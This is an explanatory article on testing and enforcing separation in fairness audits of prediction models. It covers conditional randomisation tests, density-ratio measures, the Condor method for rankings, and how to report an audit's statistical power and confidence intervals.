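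If the attribute helps to predict Ŷ once the label is known, the error is lower with the real attributes than with nearly all the artificial ones, and p is small. The preprint has the inequality in the last step reversed, which would give clear violations a p-value near 1, but its results fit the version above.

In the paper's simulated example, 90% of people belong to one group, and each group's outcome depends on a different feature. Ordinary regression had a typical error of 1.79 for the majority and 4.96 for the minority, and the test gave p = 0.001. A model trained with the paper's penalty had errors of 3.35 and 3.07, and the test gave p = 0.452. In this example, a linear model can satisfy separation only if it gives both features equal weight. The best such model has an error of 3.02 in both groups, and the trained model came fairly close to it. The p-value of 0.452 means only that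 the test found no clear violation, and it isn't the probability that separation holds.

Because the test scores the auxiliary model by squared error, it mainly detects differences in average predictions and can miss other differences. The guarantee against false alarms holds for any test statistic, so an auditor could look for some of these other differences by also trying to predict the square of the score.

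### The same comparison as a penalty

For training, Romano and colleagues minimise

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · D[(Ŷ,A,Y), (Ŷ,Ã,Y)],

where D measures how well a second network can tell real triples from artificial ones. This resembles the random sampler of Sohn, Song and Lin, but it needs no correcting weights because the artificial attributes already depend on the label. A further term penalises any difference between Cov(Ŷ,A) and Cov(Ŷ,Ã), which makes training more stable.

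The experiments compared this penalty with an adversarial method and the HGR penalty of Mary and colleagues in predicting medical usage for 15,656 people, violent crime in 1,994 communities, and the priority of nursery school applications. Models trained without a penalty had low p-values. With the penalties, the p-values were mostly spread between 0 and 1 over 20 random splits, as they would be under separation, except for a linear adversarial model on the nursery data. In the two regression tasks, the new penalty gave slightly more accurate predictions than the other two methods.

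Romano and colleagues chose each method's settings partly by whether its models passed the fair dummies test, and they used the whole dataset to do so. They acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic. The results are therefore weaker evidence for the HGR penalty than they would be if the test had played no part in training.

### If the artificial attributes are wrong

The p-value is guaranteed to be valid only if the artificial attributes are drawn from the true P(A|Y), which an auditor usually has to estimate. Suppose an auditor of the original lender assigns artificial groups by coin toss, ignoring the label, and uses the overall approval gap as the test statistic. The artificial gaps will be around zero, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The real gap is 18 points, so the auditor will find a violation even though separation holds. With the correct probabilities,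 the artificial gaps would also average 18 points.

The statistic that Romano and colleagues use is less vulnerable to this error. If the auxiliary model has learned to rely only on the label, it will predict equally well with any artificial attributes. But if it fits the label poorly, it may use the attribute as a stand-in for the label, and the same error can occur.

In training, a wrong P(A|Y) affects the two parts of the penalty differently. With a perfect second network, D is still lowest under separation, by the argument given earlier for the random sampler. The covariance term may not be lowest under separation. If the artificial attributes do not depend on the label, their covariance with the prediction is zero, and the term pushes the model towards demographic parity.

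When the label is discrete, the test can shuffle attributes among records with the same label, so it doesn't need an estimate of P(A|Y). When the label is continuous, the test avoids the limit set by Shah and Peters's theorem only by assuming that its estimate of P(A|Y) is good. That assumption may be reasonable for an insurer with many years of claims records, because estimating P(A|Y) requires drivers' ages and claim costs but not the new model's predictions.

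### Density ratios

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, turn the measurement of separation into a guessing task. For two groups, separation means that the ratio P(ŷ|a,y) / P(ŷ|b,y) always equals 1. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio is

(odds of group a given Ŷ and Y) / (odds of group a given Y alone).

An auditor trains one classifier for each set of odds and averages the ratio over the dataset. The method needs only predictions, outcomes and group membership, so it also works for decisions made by people.

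For the altered lender, the odds that a repayer belongs to group a are 2. The odds are 2.67 among approved repayers and 1 among refused ones, and dividing each by 2 gives ratios of 1.33 and 0.5. The average ratio over all applicants is 1.05. If the odds are exact, this average is never below 1, and it equals 1 only under separation. It also depends on which group comes first, and swapping the groups gives 1.04.

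Steinberg and colleagues also estimate conditional mutual information with the same classifiers and divide it by H(A|Y), which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations with 1,000 cases, they found:

| Difference between the groups' scores | Average ratio | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | −0.006 |
| Spread only | 1.73 | 0.324 |
| Average | 9.71 | 0.890 |

True mutual information can't be negative, so the first value reflects estimation error. The second row is encouraging because comparing average scores would miss this violation. *Fast Fair Regression* uses the mutual information estimate as a training penalty, with a least-squares classifier that can be refit with a formula at each step.

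A classifier may fail to predict the group because the model is fair or because the classifier is poor, and Steinberg and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell which. They also note that one person with a near-zero probability in the denominator can dominate the average ratio.

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, show how much the choice of classifier matters. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets, scored the models' fairness using different classifiers, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two classifiers put the models in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order. For separation, the correlations with the ranking from ordinary logistic regression were:

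| Classifier | Law School | Communities and Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

The agreement in the first two rows is not very reassuring, because ridge and lasso are both logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. When the classifier could draw curved boundaries, the ranking of the models sometimes changed completely.

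Extreme probabilities are part of the cause. For one model of the crime data, the demographic parity ratio was 79.78, and the classifier gave 112 communities a probability above 0.999. Capping probabilities at 0.99 reduced the ratio to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94, which is below the lowest value the exact average can take.

Almajed and colleagues also simulated groups at increasing distances from each other. For separation, the rank correlation between logistic regression and the polynomial kernel fell from 0.92 for the closest groups to 0.09 for the most distant. At the greatest distance, 3.9 standard deviations, the exact average ratio is about 2 million. Nearly all of that average comes from predictions so extreme that a sample of 1,000 people would rarely contain one, so no classifier could estimate the average reliably. Capping probabilities at 0.99 made the simulated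 rankings more consistent but gave mixed results on the real data. The normalised information measure should be less sensitive to extreme predictions because it averages logarithms, though the study examined only ratios.

### Condor and what it conditions on

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) presents Condor, a method for auditors who can see a ranking of people but can't query the system that produced it. Condor measures conditional dependence, but it conditions on task-relevant features instead of the true label, so it tests conditional demographic parity rather than separation. The income lender would pass this test if income counted as task-relevant, even though it violates separation.

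Condor uses kernels to remove what the task-relevant features explain in the ranking and in the protected attributes. It then calculates the distance correlation between the two remainders, a score from 0 to 1. It obtains a p-value by drawing artificial attributes from an estimate of their distribution given the features. As with the fair dummies test, the p-value is exact only if that distribution is known.

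To check their method, Condor, Ferrara and colleagues replaced the protected attribute with random noise in experiments on COMPAS and Adult. Condor correctly showed no influence, while two of the three competing methods showed some. They prove that conditional independence makes Condor's exact score zero, but a zero score doesn't prove conditional independence, because opposite effects at different feature values can cancel. They also caution that scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

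### What an audit should report

An audit should give the number of held-out people for each combination of label and group, because the total can conceal nearly empty strata. Suppose an auditor finds that a lender approves 80% of group a's repayers and 60% of group b's. What this shows depends on how many repayers the auditor checked:

| Repayers checked (a / b) | 95% interval for the gap | Smallest gap the audit would probably detect |
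|---|---|---|
| 600 / 300 | 14 to 26 points | 8 points |
| 60 / 30 | 0 to 40 points | 25 points |
| 20 / 10 | −15 to 55 points | 43 points |

The last column assumes an 80% chance of detection and approval rates near 80%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends calculating the smallest detectable disparity for each group's size and marking a "no-power zone" where the data can't reveal unfairness. Otherwise, a small audit that finds no disparity can look like evidence of fairness. An auditor who tests many strata also has to allow for the number of tests. With 20 independent strata and a 5% false alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

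Data support the claim that separation approximately holds only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a tolerance chosen beforehand. Suppose the auditor will accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points in approval rates among repayers. With 600 repayers in one group and 300 in the other, the interval would run from −5.5 to 5.5 points even if both approval rates were exactly 80%, so the audit would be slightly too small to support the claim.

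With a continuous label, the auditor can report an interval for the average covariance within strata, along with the regressions used to compute it. This interval doesn't bound other forms of dependence. Romano and colleagues said in 2020 that nobody knew how to certify exact separation in regression or to bound the violation precisely. They also suggest giving each person a set of possible labels that contains the true one at least 90% of the time in every group. This guarantee holds for finite samples, but it isn't evidence of separation, because models that violated separation achieved the same coverage in their nursery experiment.

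The audit should also include a second measure that the developer didn't use in training, preferably one that detects different violations. For example, if the training penalty compared average scores, the auditor could compare the spread of scores or the error rates at several thresholds. The auditor should choose this measure before seeing the results. If the developer changes the model after a failed audit, the next audit needs data from new people.
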